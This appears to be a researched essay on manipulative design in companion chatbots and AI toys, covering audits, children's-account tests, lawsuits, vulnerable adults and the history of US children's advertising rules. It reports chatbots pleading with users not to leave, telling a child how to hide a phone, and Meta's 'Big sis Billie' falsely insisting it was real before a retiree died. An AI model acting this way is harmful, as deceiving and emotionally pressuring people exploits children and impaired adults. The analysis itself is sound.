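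Design choices are easier to identify in the parts of an app that a language model doesn't write. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, the five most-used apps that met their criteria. For each app, a researcher followed a script that covered signing up, free use, and buying and cancelling a subscription. Two researchers then independently annotated recordings of the later stages. They identified 87 cases of what they call information-flow dark patterns, in which an app misleads users or delays or hides information they need.

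HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement each time the user opened a chat and suggested similar characters each time the user closed one. Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games. Developers chose to add these features, independently of anything the chatbots had learned.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. In 2025, Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". This is the same kind of appeal as a companion's plea, but it appeared in the app's account settings. The paper analyses 334 Reddit entries about compulsive chatbot use and acknowledges that some critics see too little evidence of harm to call this addiction. Posts from people who already consider themselves addicted also can't show how common the problem is.

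### Tests on children's accounts

Researchers have mostly studied how companion chatbots treat minors by having adults pose as children. In the largest such test, ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, adults from two US campaign groups spent 50 hours on Character.AI as five invented children aged 12 to 15. They registered every account as a minor's. Because the minimum age was 13, they registered the 12-year-old as 13 but told each chatbot she was 12.

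For each child, the testers picked ten chatbots that might appeal to someone of that age and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each for 15 minutes, then spent another 30 to 60 minutes with each of the 26 that came up with ideas and asked questions. They counted 669 harmful replies and classified 173 of them as "emotional manipulation and addiction". That category also includes claims to be human and encouragement to keep secrets, so the 173 replies were not all attempts to keep a child talking. A false claim to be real can be dangerous in itself. In 2025, a cognitively impaired man died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real.

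The testers often led the conversation. The tester playing 14-year-old Amir told a chatbot based on the Spider-Man character Gwen Stacy that he was lonely without her and that school was in the way. The chatbot first suggested using his free time better or negotiating with his parents. When he proposed sneaking his phone into school, it called this a great idea and explained how to hide the phone. The exchange shows that the chatbot would go along with such a plan, but not how often it would suggest one itself.

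The notifications are stronger evidence, because the testers did nothing to prompt them except take breaks. Many characters then sent messages urging them to return. One told "Amir" that she was growing impatient, and the "12-year-old" received several emails. Character.AI must have built a system to send these messages, even if a language model wrote the words.

Tests of AI toys are smaller. Murray and colleagues bought Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, along with Curio's Grok, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Two of the four toys discouraged testers from leaving. One online summary, *trouble in toyland*, reports that Robot MINI couldn't stay connected to the internet, in which case the result is two out of three.

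Common Sense Media had adults test Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, combining planned questions with free play. When a tester asked to talk all night, Miko 3 answered "Of course". When another raised concerns about overuse, Bondu insisted, "I'm real as your friend." Bondu did flag for parents a series of statements about self-harm, but the testers found no such safeguard for attachment in any of the toys. As on Character.AI, some of the prompts were leading, and a toy that agrees with everything would have responded to them in the same way. For example, one tester told Miko 3 "I love you" before it said how happy their chats made it.

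None of these tests involved real children or compared the products with anything else. Groups that advocate for children or consumers ran them, and those groups were looking for problems. The tests show that a minor's account did not prevent this behavior, but we can't tell from them how often children encounter it or whether it keeps them talking.

Curio told Klein that it designs its toys with "parent permission and control at the center". The makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not respond. The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* reports that, after the tests by Murray and colleagues, Curio described its safeguards as "meticulously designed" and said it was working to address concerns. Curio did not explain in either reply why a toy would discourage a child from leaving.

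### Lawsuits and changes for under-18s

A lawsuit could reveal how a company trained its companions, because the people suing can demand internal documents, but the best-known case ended before trial. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that Character.AI had made its chatbots seem human to keep children hooked, and that one had encouraged her son's obsession with it.

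In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product, for which its maker could be liable, when a claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so she did not decide how the company trained its chatbots or whether they contributed to the death. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas without making the terms public.

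The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleged in August 2025 that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death.

While these cases were under way and states were passing new laws, several companies restricted what minors could use:

- **Character.AI** announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day. It also introduced new age checks and offered teenagers interactive stories instead.
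- **Meta** announced in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls.
- **OpenAI** introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. In November it cut off FoloToy after the tests of Kumma. FoloToy withdrew the bear, but was selling it again within weeks.

Character.AI's change goes furthest because companions can't plead with children who are blocked from talking to them. But it works only if the company knows which users are children. ParentsTogether Action found that as late as August 2025 the app did not verify ages, so a child could open an adult account. All these measures control access, and none reveals what the companies reward their models for.

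### Where does a plea come from?

A companion product can produce the same manipulative reply because the company trained it to hold attention, because it is playing a written character, or because it is imitating human talk. The reply alone doesn't show which cause is responsible, though the companies' critics often treat it as proof of the first.

The most alarming reply in Chen and Hiniker's study came when a woman tried to break up with her companion on Character.AI and it threatened to kill itself. The threat probably came from how the character was written, since another user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness. Similarly, one of the characters that pressed "Amir" to come back had a description saying she was so loving that "she would glue you to her ceiling".

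Many toy makers may not train a model. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* describes a March 2026 investigation by U.S. PIRG Education Fund, which found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models. The investigators also built simulated teddy-bear chatbots in under 15 minutes. A company that rents a model writes the toy's instructions, but someone else did most of the training. The model's supplier may not even know about the toy. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI told the site it had no direct relationship with the toy maker Alilo and was investigating whether Alilo used its models.

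The farewell study contains some evidence against training as the main cause. Chai is the only one of the six companies known to have published an account of choosing replies by how long they keep people talking, yet its app used manipulative farewells the least of the five apps that used them. Advertising, which makes time in an app valuable, doesn't predict the result either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the two highest rates of those five apps and Chai had the lowest.

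The two tactics the apps used most, suggesting that the user is leaving too soon and pleading neglect, added the least time to conversations in the experiment. The missing-out line, which added by far the most time and didn't make people want to quit, was only the fourth most common. If training had taught these companions to keep people from leaving, the most effective lines should have become the most common. This pattern looks more like imitation of clingy people than efficient optimization.

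That argument has limits. Chai described its system in 2023 and may have changed it since. Regular users may respond to pleading differently from strangers in an experiment. A company might also reward its AI for return visits or subscriptions rather than for how long users stay after saying goodbye. Finally, the experiment used only one line for each tactic, and another pleading line might have done better.

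De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulation in Flourish, which they take as a sign that an app's purpose affects how it behaves. Since a companion can let users leave without manipulating them, the other companies could presumably have prevented their apps' manipulative replies, but that doesn't show they intended them.

Engagement could also shape which companions users meet, without any training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked characters at random from the popular ones each app displayed. If possessive characters keep people talking and apps promote the characters people talk to most, possessive characters will spread even if none of them changes. This could happen without anyone intending it, and examining how a company trained its model would not reveal it.

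A companion's pleading can keep a child up late whether it comes from the character's description or from the reward used in training. Rauh and colleagues accordingly use a definition of dark patterns that covers any interface that benefits its designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. A company can rewrite a character's description in an afternoon, but if the reward is responsible, deleting one pleading line may only lead the next round of training to produce another.

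A company could test whether training on engagement makes its model plead more by giving it the same character descriptions before and after that training and counting the pleas. Outsiders can only repeat the same goodbyes after each update, or check whether an account that always stays when asked gets more pleas than one that always leaves. The farewell audit couldn't detect whether a product learns about individual users in this way, because every conversation started afresh.

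## Which adults are in the same position as children?

Young children struggle to recognize persuasion because they are still acquiring the abilities it requires, such as working out what other people want and stopping to apply what they know. Some adults have lost those abilities, and others never fully acquired them. If capacity is what matters, these adults need protection for the same reason children do. Age is a poor guide to capacity among eighty-year-olds, though it is a reasonable one among six-year-olds.

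### Old age is a poor guide

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) tried a fake scam on 644 people from the Chicago area, whose average age was about 86. They invented a government agency and used letters, emails and phone calls to warn each person of suspicious activity on their benefits file. Of the 203 people who spoke to the caller, 106 fell for it, meaning they showed no suspicion, confirmed account details or gave part of their Social Security number.

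Those 106 people were no older on average than the people who were suspicious or never answered. People with dementia fell for the scam more often. Of the 19 who spoke to the caller, 15 fell for it, compared with 91 of the 184 people without dementia. But about six out of seven of those who fell for it did not have dementia, so a rule protecting only people with that diagnosis would have missed most of them.

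The people who fell for it scored lowest on awareness of scams, which is close to what Friestad and Wright call persuasion knowledge. This remained true when the researchers left out everyone with dementia. Loneliness and general trust in others made no detectable difference.

Nearly everyone in the study was over 65, so it can't show whether old people are easier to deceive than young ones. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) report in *Age differences in trust and fraud* that research has not reached a consensus on that question. Age may still matter in combination with other factors. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, for example, links falling for fraudulent emails to the combination of older age, lower cognition and a gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

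### Dementia and mild cognitive impairment

Even dementia is too broad a category, because different types affect trust differently. In *Inappropriate trusting behaviour in dementia*, Chokesuwattanaskul, Penn and colleagues (2024) asked the carers of 107 patients whether the patient was more gullible or incautious with other people than they had been ten years earlier. The table also gives each group's median score on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common test of general cognition.

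| Type of dementia | Patients | Misplaced trust | Median cognition score (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic variant (loss of word meanings) | 22 | 55% | 23.5 |
| Behavioral variant (changed personality and conduct) | 27 | 44% | 25 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 34 | 24% | 18.5 |
| Nonfluent variant (effortful speech) | 24 | 17% | 25.5 |

The patients with Alzheimer's disease had the lowest cognition scores, but their carers reported misplaced trust less than half as often as carers of patients with the semantic variant. A doctor or company that screened people with a general cognition test could therefore miss many of those most at risk. Within the Alzheimer's group, however, patients with lower scores tended to have more misplaced trust.

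In the behavioral variant, patients who trusted too readily were more likely to be disinhibited or to have an altered response to pain. Chokesuwattanaskul and colleagues suggest that such patients may be less sensitive to bad consequences in general. If so, some might recognize a manipulative message and go along with it anyway, and explaining the tactic would not help them much. The evidence comes from carers' reports about small groups, with no healthy people of the same age for comparison.

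Other studies test recognition itself. In *Studying Social Cognition in Patients with Schizophrenia and Patients with Frontotemporal Dementia*, Kosmidis, Aretouli and colleagues (2008) showed patients filmed conversations containing lies and sarcasm. Patients with frontotemporal dementia, the family that includes the other three types in the table, did poorly only when they had to rely on cues such as tone of voice. Results for Alzheimer's disease conflict. *The importance of being apt* describes two studies in which patients understood sarcasm as well as healthy people did and one in which they did worse.

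People with mild cognitive impairment have memory problems but can still manage daily life. *An Examination of the Motives for Attributing and Interpreting Deception* (Tilkeridou, Moraitou and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 of them to imagine a game in which a partner rolls a die and reports the result. The partner receives the reported number in euros, and the patient receives whatever is left of six euros. A partner who reports a six takes all the money, so a six ought to arouse suspicion.

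Even when the patients sensed that something was wrong, they tended neither to suspect a lie nor to want to see the die. A group of 55 young adults did both more readily, but they were also much younger and better educated than the patients, so the researchers don't attribute the whole difference to the impairment. Still, the result suggests that people can lose the habit of checking while they still have some sense that a situation is odd.

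### Brain injury and intellectual disability

The evidence is thinner for adults whose impairment comes from a stroke or another brain injury. Tilkeridou and colleagues cite research in which patients with damage to the right side of the brain, especially the middle of the prefrontal cortex, were worse at detecting lies. That research links this difficulty to theory of mind, which children also need in order to understand persuasive intent. Many strokes leave theory of mind intact, so a history of stroke doesn't by itself put an adult in a child's position.

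Adults with an intellectual disability have had trouble with reasoning or learning since childhood. They seem the closest match to children, but there is little direct evidence on how well they recognize persuasion. One likely reason is that researchers often leave them out of studies, partly because they assume these adults can't give informed consent (Horner-Johnson and Bailey, 2013, *Assessing Understanding and Obtaining Consent From Adults With Intellectual Disabilities*).

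Studies of autistic adults are sometimes used to fill this gap, but autism is a different condition and many autistic people have no intellectual disability. Verrette and Bentley (2025) showed high-pressure sales messages to 83 autistic and 79 non-autistic people. The autistic group recognized the messages as advertising less often and felt more anxious, but was no more willing to click on them. As with children, poorer recognition did not change behavior.

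### The case of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired cook in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to work. Horwitz (2025) reported his story for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with his family and a transcript of his chats. By early 2025, when he was 76, he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighborhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

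On Facebook Messenger, Wongbandue exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a character created by Meta. His first message was the letter "T", and according to his daughter, every reply after that was flirtatious. He told the chatbot he had suffered a stroke and was confused. When it wrote that it had romantic feelings for him, he suggested they meet first, and it proposed a visit. He asked repeatedly whether the chatbot was real. It replied "I'm REAL" and gave him an address in New York City.

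On the evening of March 25 he hurried off with a suitcase to catch a train. He fell near a parking lot, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

Wongbandue had doubts and asked the right question, whether the chatbot was real, but he made the mistake of asking the chatbot itself and accepting its answer. His daughter thinks he probably would not have gone if it hadn't claimed to be real. Meta's internal rules did not forbid its chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. A notice at the top of the chat stated that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, near a blue check mark, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles.

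Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. That supports the claim that the company wanted engaging characters, but it doesn't show that training on engagement produced these replies. There is also no sign that the chatbot had singled him out. Four months after his death, Big sis Billie and other Meta characters were still suggesting meetings to a Reuters reporter and assuring the reporter that they were real. This fits the weaker version of the concern, in which an agent behaves the same way with everybody, though most adults would not have packed a suitcase in response.

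### Comfort from a robot seal

Companion agents can also help people with impaired judgment. The most studied example is PARO, a robotic baby seal that moves its head and flippers, coos, and responds to touch and sound. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a systematic review, found three studies in which PARO improved or stabilized people's quality of life, three in which it improved their mood, and two in which it reduced loneliness. In two others, people needed less medication for symptoms such as anxiety.

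The trials are often small, and their results are uneven. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* summarizes a New Zealand trial with 17 people in each group. There was no main effect on quality of life, and depression and loneliness decreased slightly, although residents touched and talked to PARO more than they did a resident dog.

*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* assigned six group homes to offer PARO either once or three times a week for a month. Among the 85 residents with dementia, the more frequent sessions reduced the burden on carers by 3.29 points on a standard questionnaire (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). The residents' symptoms improved by 1.98 points, which was not statistically significant. The trial had no group without the robot.

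The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow objected to this kind of care in 2006. They argued that people want others to care about them, not just to feel cared for. A robot can't care about anyone, so a resident who takes comfort in its displays of affection is getting an imitation of what she wants. They considered it unethical to substitute robots for real company, and predicted that care homes short of money would use them to reduce human contact.

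Russell Blackford replied to Robert Sparrow in 2012 that indulging in a little fantasy about a robot pet is not a serious moral failing. The same year, Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey treated deception as a real drawback to weigh against the benefits, including the conversations a robot can start between people.

The comfort PARO gives may not require a false belief. A woman who strokes it and calls it a good boy may be pretending, as children do with dolls. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which people with less cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from PARO. They are presumably the most likely to know that it is a robot, so at least some of the benefit probably doesn't depend on deception. The review also describes a study in which people with severe dementia had a stable quality of life while using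 PARO and took less psychiatric medication.

Correcting someone who does believe that the seal is alive may not be kind, because she may forget the correction within minutes and be upset each time she hears it. But because she can't object to the arrangement, her carers have more reason to ask whether it is for her benefit or theirs. The prediction about human contact is easier to test. In an 18-month study summarized in *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*, 30 residents had sessions with either PARO or a stuffed lion. They talked more to PARO, and both groups interacted more with staff. That is encouraging, but a study can't show whether a home will spend less on staff once it owns the robot.

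PARO is a poor guide to companions that run on language models, because it can't make a claim. A resident who believes the seal loves her will go on stroking it, whereas Wongbandue acted on his false belief by leaving for the train station. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) warns that companion AIs create a risk of exploitation because their makers design long-term interaction to build emotional bonds. Such a companion may still be worth having. Linda Wongbandue said that many people her age are depressed and that she would not mind an AI that helped someone out of a slump, but she objected to the romance.

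### Do ordinary adults belong in the same category?

People spend years learning how salespeople and advertisers behave, but hardly anyone has years of experience with a persuader that remembers every conversation and never gets tired. On this argument, almost every adult is a beginner at dealing with one. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, add that informing people may not be enough, because social robots trigger responses that people find hard to suppress even when they know they are dealing with a machine.

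In one experiment, a robot pressed people to continue a tedious task. The participants knew they could stop at any time, but nearly half obeyed, and many of those who did believed the robot was broken or mistaken. Some said they had obeyed because a robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected. In the line test, by contrast, adults who doubted the robots' abilities ignored them. So doubting a machine's abilities doesn't reliably protect people from its influence.

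Even people experienced with older kinds of persuasion, such as advertising, can be swayed by them. *Interdisciplinary Examination of the Communication Effect of Herbal Product Advertisements* (Kasapoğlu, Kasapoğlu and Dülger) found that health claims made older adults more inclined to buy herbal products, even those who understood advertising well.

One objection to this argument is that it stretches the category of vulnerable people until it protects no one in particular. If everybody is vulnerable, a regulator can't use the category to decide whose complaints to investigate first, and a company can't use it to decide which users need extra care. Treating everybody as vulnerable also obscures large differences between people. Most adults in the farewell experiment left within a minute or two, whatever the chatbot wrote. They can also ask a friend about a suspicious message, and they will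 get better at spotting these tactics as chatbots become familiar, while a person with dementia is likely to get worse at it.

Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Ordinary adults can be fooled, which is a reason to have rules about what any companion may do, but this does not put them in the same position as a six-year-old or a man who gets lost near his own home. Berzuk and colleagues cite the researchers DiPaola and Calo, who object that the law usually treats vulnerability as a fixed status, even though vulnerability changes with circumstances and a designer can deliberately create it. Berzuk and colleagues compare the makers of social robots to bars, which have a legal duty to look after their customers because they profit from selling something that weakens people's judgment. A bar owes that duty to a competent adult who has drunk too much, even if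 no one classified him as vulnerable when he walked in.

### No birthday marks the line

Protecting children as a group isn't insulting, because everyone has been a child and the restrictions end on a known date. An adult who loses the same freedoms because of a diagnosis may never get them back, and the decision is a judgment about that person. The European Union's ban on AI that exploits vulnerability covers disability as well as age, but banning exploitation is much less intrusive than restricting which products people may use.

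Many people who would fall under such a rule already feel excluded. In *The Meaning of Ageing and the Educational Intervention*, older adults with mild intellectual disability said that they did not have the same rights as others, and one complained of not being allowed to take part in society. They also distrusted people in authority who had failed to understand what help they needed, so the common picture of such adults as trusting everyone is too simple. If a companion app turned them away, they might reasonably see it as another exclusion.

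A diagnosis also comes too late for some people, and Wongbandue did not have one. *Practical judgment in aging* compared 93 adults aged 60 to 90. Those who had noticed their own decline but did not have mild cognitive impairment had higher ratings of vulnerability to financial exploitation than those with no sign of decline. *Conceptualisation of financial capability in adults with acquired cognitive impairment* includes a model in which becoming easier to exploit is itself an early sign of the brain changes behind Alzheimer's disease. If that model is correct, some people will be at risk before a doctor could diagnose them.

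Assessing capacity directly avoids relying on a label, but it suits some decisions better than others. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have capacity and bases assessment on whether a person can make a particular decision at a particular time. That works for selling a house, but a relationship with a companion agent consists of hundreds of small decisions to keep talking, none of which would seem important enough to assess. On the day Wongbandue left home, his wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, his wife hid his phone, and his son called the police. The officers would have stopped a six-year-old from leaving, but they told the family that they could not stop Wongbandue, and persuaded him to carry a tracking device.

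A company could look for signs of impairment in the conversation instead, and sometimes these are obvious, as when Wongbandue wrote that he'd had a stroke and was confused. But the company would have to guess about users' health from their private messages, and some guesses would be wrong. An agent trained on engagement could also use these signs, and could learn that confused users are more likely to stay.

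## Why were children's advertising rules tied to what children can understand?

Regulators of children's television faced a similar problem half a century ago. They believed young children could not recognize persuasion, but they had to write rules for broadcasts that reached people of every age at once. In the United States, the regulators were the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices.

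### Separating advertisements from programmes

In 1970 a Massachusetts campaign group, Action for Children's Television, asked the FCC to ban advertising from children's programmes and to make every station show at least 14 hours of such programmes a week. The FCC gathered more than 100,000 comments and turned down both requests in October 1974, according to the D.C. Circuit's ruling in the group's later lawsuit, *Action for Children's Television v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977).

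The FCC instead issued a policy statement, reasoning that children trust commercials far more than adults do, and that very young children do not distinguish advertisements from programmes or understand that a commercial is meant to sell something. Children also watch television long before they can read, so television gave advertisers a younger audience than any other medium. The FCC therefore expected broadcasters to separate advertisements clearly from programmes, limit advertising time, and avoid host selling, in which a programme's own character or presenter sells to the children watching it.

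Separating programs from commercials gives a child a cue, such as a pause or an announcement, which helps only if she understands it. A limit on advertising time helps regardless of what she understands, because she sees fewer commercials.

The FCC objected to host selling because it blurs the line between programme and advertisement, and because it takes unfair advantage of the trust children place in a character. The second objection applies even to a child who knows she is watching an advertisement. It also fits the much later experiment with the vlogger Enzo Knol, in which understanding the selling intent made no detectable difference to how children with a strong bond to him rated the brand.

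The FCC refused to ban advertising because advertising paid for the programmes. It left the details to the broadcasters' trade association. By 1976, the association's code would allow nine and a half minutes of advertising and other non-programme material an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, down from 16 in the early 1970s. Action for Children's Television complained that the broadcasters had settled these terms with the FCC's chairman in a private meeting, but the court upheld the FCC's decision.

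The broadcasters abandoned their code in the early 1980s after an antitrust case, and the FCC dropped its guidelines on advertising time in 1984. Five years later the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (1989) held a hearing on a bill to restore limits, and Congress passed the Children's Television Act in 1990. The Act limits advertising in children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends, a minute more than the old code allowed, and 12 minutes an hour on weekdays.

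### The kidvid proposal

The FTC attempted something much bolder. In April 1978 it proposed a rule that became known as "kidvid", with three main parts:

1. A ban on all television advertising to audiences that included a significant share of children too young to understand its selling purpose.
2. A ban on television advertising of the foods that do most harm to teeth, where the audience included a significant share of older children, roughly 8 to 11.
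3. A requirement that companies advertising other sugared foods to those older children also pay for health or nutrition messages.

The first part was based on children's failure to recognize persuasion. The second assumed that older children recognized it but could not weigh eating a sweet now against getting tooth decay later.

Westen, who ran the proceeding for the FTC, gives the legal argument in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006). The agency could act only against practices that were unfair or deceptive, so its staff had to explain how a truthful cereal commercial could deceive anyone. They started from older cases in which the FTC had stopped companies from dressing actors as doctors in advertisements. Those advertisements deceived by leaving out the important fact that no doctor was recommending the product.

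The fact that a message is an advertisement is also important. Adults don't need to be told this about a commercial, because they already know it and discount what they hear. A four-year-old doesn't know it, so for her the same commercial leaves out something essential. One psychologist said that a very young child sees Tony the Tiger, the cartoon mascot of a sugared cereal, as a friend who loves her and wants her to eat the cereal so that she will grow up big and strong. Even if everything the tiger says about the cereal is true, she misunderstands why he is saying it.

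The staff drew a second comparison, with subliminal advertising, messages supposedly too brief for viewers to notice. The FTC regarded advertisements that got around people's mental defences as deceptive, and the staff thought that a commercial did the same to a child who had no defences yet. (Subliminal advertising itself turned out to be a hoax, according to Westen.)

The proposal followed a long legal tradition, since the law already let minors escape contracts and barred them from many kinds of work. In his lecture *Stoning the National Nanny*, Michael Pertschuk, who chaired the FTC at the time of the proposal, called it a conservative extension of old rules against exploiting children commercially. He objected to turning children of three, four and five into "programmed pleaders for advertised products".

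The omission argument holds only if knowing the missing fact would change what a person does, and research on whether understanding an advertisement changes what children want has given it little support. The argument looks strongest for the youngest children, who cannot even ask about the missing fact, but studies have rarely tested them.

### Why the FTC gave up

The proceeding produced 60,000 pages of written comments and another 6,000 of testimony. In March 1981 the FTC's staff recommended ending it, and the FTC did so that autumn. The staff still concluded that children six and under could not understand or evaluate the persuasive message of advertising, but they saw no workable remedy.

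A notice would not help children who cannot understand what a commercial is for, because they would not understand the explanation either. The remaining option was a ban, which required some way to identify the programmes that young children watched.

According to *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004), the ban would have covered one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, if it had applied wherever children aged two to six made up half the audience. Lowering the threshold to 30 percent would have added no programmes. At 20 percent, the ban would have covered 24 network programmes, most of them on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13 percent of their viewing. Four-fifths of the audience for those programmes could have been older people, whom the ban was not meant to protect.

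Westen remembers similar figures. Covering all of Saturday morning would have required a threshold of about 19 percent. The staff also considered banning advertisements from young children's favourite programmes, but the most popular was the adult comedy *I Love Lucy*.

A ban based on audience share would have taken income from *Captain Kangaroo*, which a Boston University study reported by Education Week (1982) found was the only children's programme that commercial television still scheduled regularly on weekdays. As broadcasters pointed out, such a ban would have done the most harm to whichever programmes served young children best.

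Mixed audiences also raise a constitutional problem in the United States, because a cereal commercial that misleads a four-year-old may be truthful to an adult watching with her. The First Amendment doesn't protect deceptive advertising, but since 1980 a government that restricts truthful advertising has had to show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds, partly because adults were entitled to see the ads.

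The parts of the proposal about sugar had different problems. The harm a food does to teeth depends on how long it sticks to them as well as how much sugar it contains, so a ban might have stopped advertisements for raisins while allowing them for soda. The staff also could not show that soft drink advertisements had changed children's ideas about nutrition.

### The politics, and the case for leaving it to parents

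By then the proposal had little support in Congress. The affected industries raised $16 million to fight it, about a quarter of the FTC's budget. Opponents included sugar, cereal, toy and broadcasting companies, as well as cigarette companies, which feared they would be next. In 1980 Congress barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for any rule on children's advertising. It also let the agency's funding lapse, which briefly shut the agency down. Ronald Reagan, elected that November, appointed a chairman who opposed the proposal.

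The public may have been more sympathetic. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Advertising Deregulation* (Pertschuk, 1982) cites a 1979 Harris poll for ABC television in which 72 percent of respondents supported banning all advertising to children under eight. But that support did not produce votes in Congress.

The most damaging criticism came from the *Washington Post*, usually an ally. Its editorial said the ban would make the FTC "a great national nanny" and was really meant to protect children from their parents' weaknesses, and parents from their children's wailing. Beales, who directed the FTC's consumer protection bureau when he wrote, agrees and thinks the agency does best when it addresses problems that parents cannot control. A parent can turn off the television or refuse to buy a cereal, and by 2004 could also choose from thousands of hours of commercial-free recordings.

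Westen replies that if parents really made the decisions, it would be odd for companies to spend $15 billion a year advertising to children. He also rejects the argument's implication that it is acceptable to deceive a child as long as she has a parent.

The second reply is a moral one that readers may not share. The first is stronger than it looks, because advertisers can profit from children without bypassing their parents. Peggy Charren, who led Action for Children's Television, argued in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Children + TV Ads* that companies used the child as a "surrogate salesman". The parent has to say no to the same child again and again, but still decides before any money is spent, so cereal is a fairly weak case for overriding parents.

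Westen and Beales disagree about why kidvid failed. Westen blames politics first and practical difficulties second, while Beales thinks Congress was reacting to an overreaching idea. Neither is neutral, since Westen ran the proceeding and Beales was arguing against new limits on junk-food advertising. But they agree on the audience figures, which alone would have defeated a ban based on audience share, even if Congress had been more supportive.

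### The ordinary-child standard

The FTC did much better when it judged individual advertisements. It treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, in a way that affects what the consumer does. When a company aims an advertisement at a particular group, the FTC considers whether it is likely to mislead a reasonable member of that group. For children's advertising, this means an ordinary-child standard, under which the FTC judges a message by its effect on an ordinary child of the targeted age.

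The FTC treated three toy commercials as deceptive because young children tend to take such pictures literally, though an adult might guess that the advertiser had used tricks. One commercial showed a ballerina doll twirling on one toe by itself, which the real doll could not do. Another used thin wires and people off screen to make toy helicopters appear to hover. The third showed a toy horse called Nugget standing up, but the toy fell over when children had it at home.

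The penalties could be substantial. Starek (1997), then an FTC commissioner, describes one toy company that had to refund buyers and write to every television station that had shown its commercials. Another paid $280,000 because its advertising made a paint sprayer look easier for children to use than it was, which broke an earlier agreement.

This approach avoided the problem that made kidvid fail. It requires only a judgment about what a child of the targeted age would take a particular commercial to mean, not a general age at which children understand persuasion. Adults also lose nothing useful when a company stops hanging its helicopters on wires in commercials.

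The companies settled these toy cases, so no court decided what an ordinary child would have believed. The cases were about what a toy could do, which the FTC could check by trying the toy. None depended on a child misunderstanding why a character was recommending it.

Children's limited understanding also counts when the FTC decides whether a practice is unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC objected to a rice commercial that showed a young child cooking alone, and to a doll commercial in which a girl of six or seven used an electric hairdryer beside a sink full of water. Adults could avoid these dangers, but children may not foresee them and often copy other children.

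### Paying by the minute to hear Santa Claus

The FTC cases closest to the problem of companion agents concerned 900 numbers, telephone lines that charged callers for listening and put the cost on the household's phone bill. In the late 1980s, several companies used these numbers to sell stories told by characters such as Santa Claus, Popeye and the Easter Bunny. The companies charged for time with a character, so the price rose with every minute a child stayed on the line.

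The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1991) includes the complaints against two of the companies, Teleline and Audio Communications. One commercial ran in New York during the cartoon *DuckTales*, just before five o'clock on a March afternoon in 1989. In it, the Easter Bunny offered tales of magic and monsters and a free gift. Teleline's commercials featured the cartoon hero He-Man and a character called Freddy Pumpkin, who promised a different scary story every day. *Two 900-Number Firms To Modify Ads for Children* (Armstrong, 1991) reported that the Easter Bunny commercials invited children to call and talk with him, but the children heard a recording.

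Teleline charged $2 for the first minute and 45 cents for each one after that. It advertised a two-minute message for $2.45, but the messages often ran longer, and a child who listened to a longer one to the end cost her parents at least $2.90. At that price, calling for a new story every day would add $87 to the phone bill in a month.

The gifts gave children another reason to call, and some required more than one call. Few young children could have claimed a gift from Teleline alone. A child had to write down an address that the recording gave quickly, wait for the phone bill, circle the right calls, add her name, address and age, and post a copy.

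The FTC accused both companies of deceiving children about the gifts, and Teleline of also understating the price. It also called the arrangement unfair because the parents who had to pay had no reasonable way to control the calls. The commercials told children to ask their parents first, but the FTC did not accept that as control because it depended on the child to ask.

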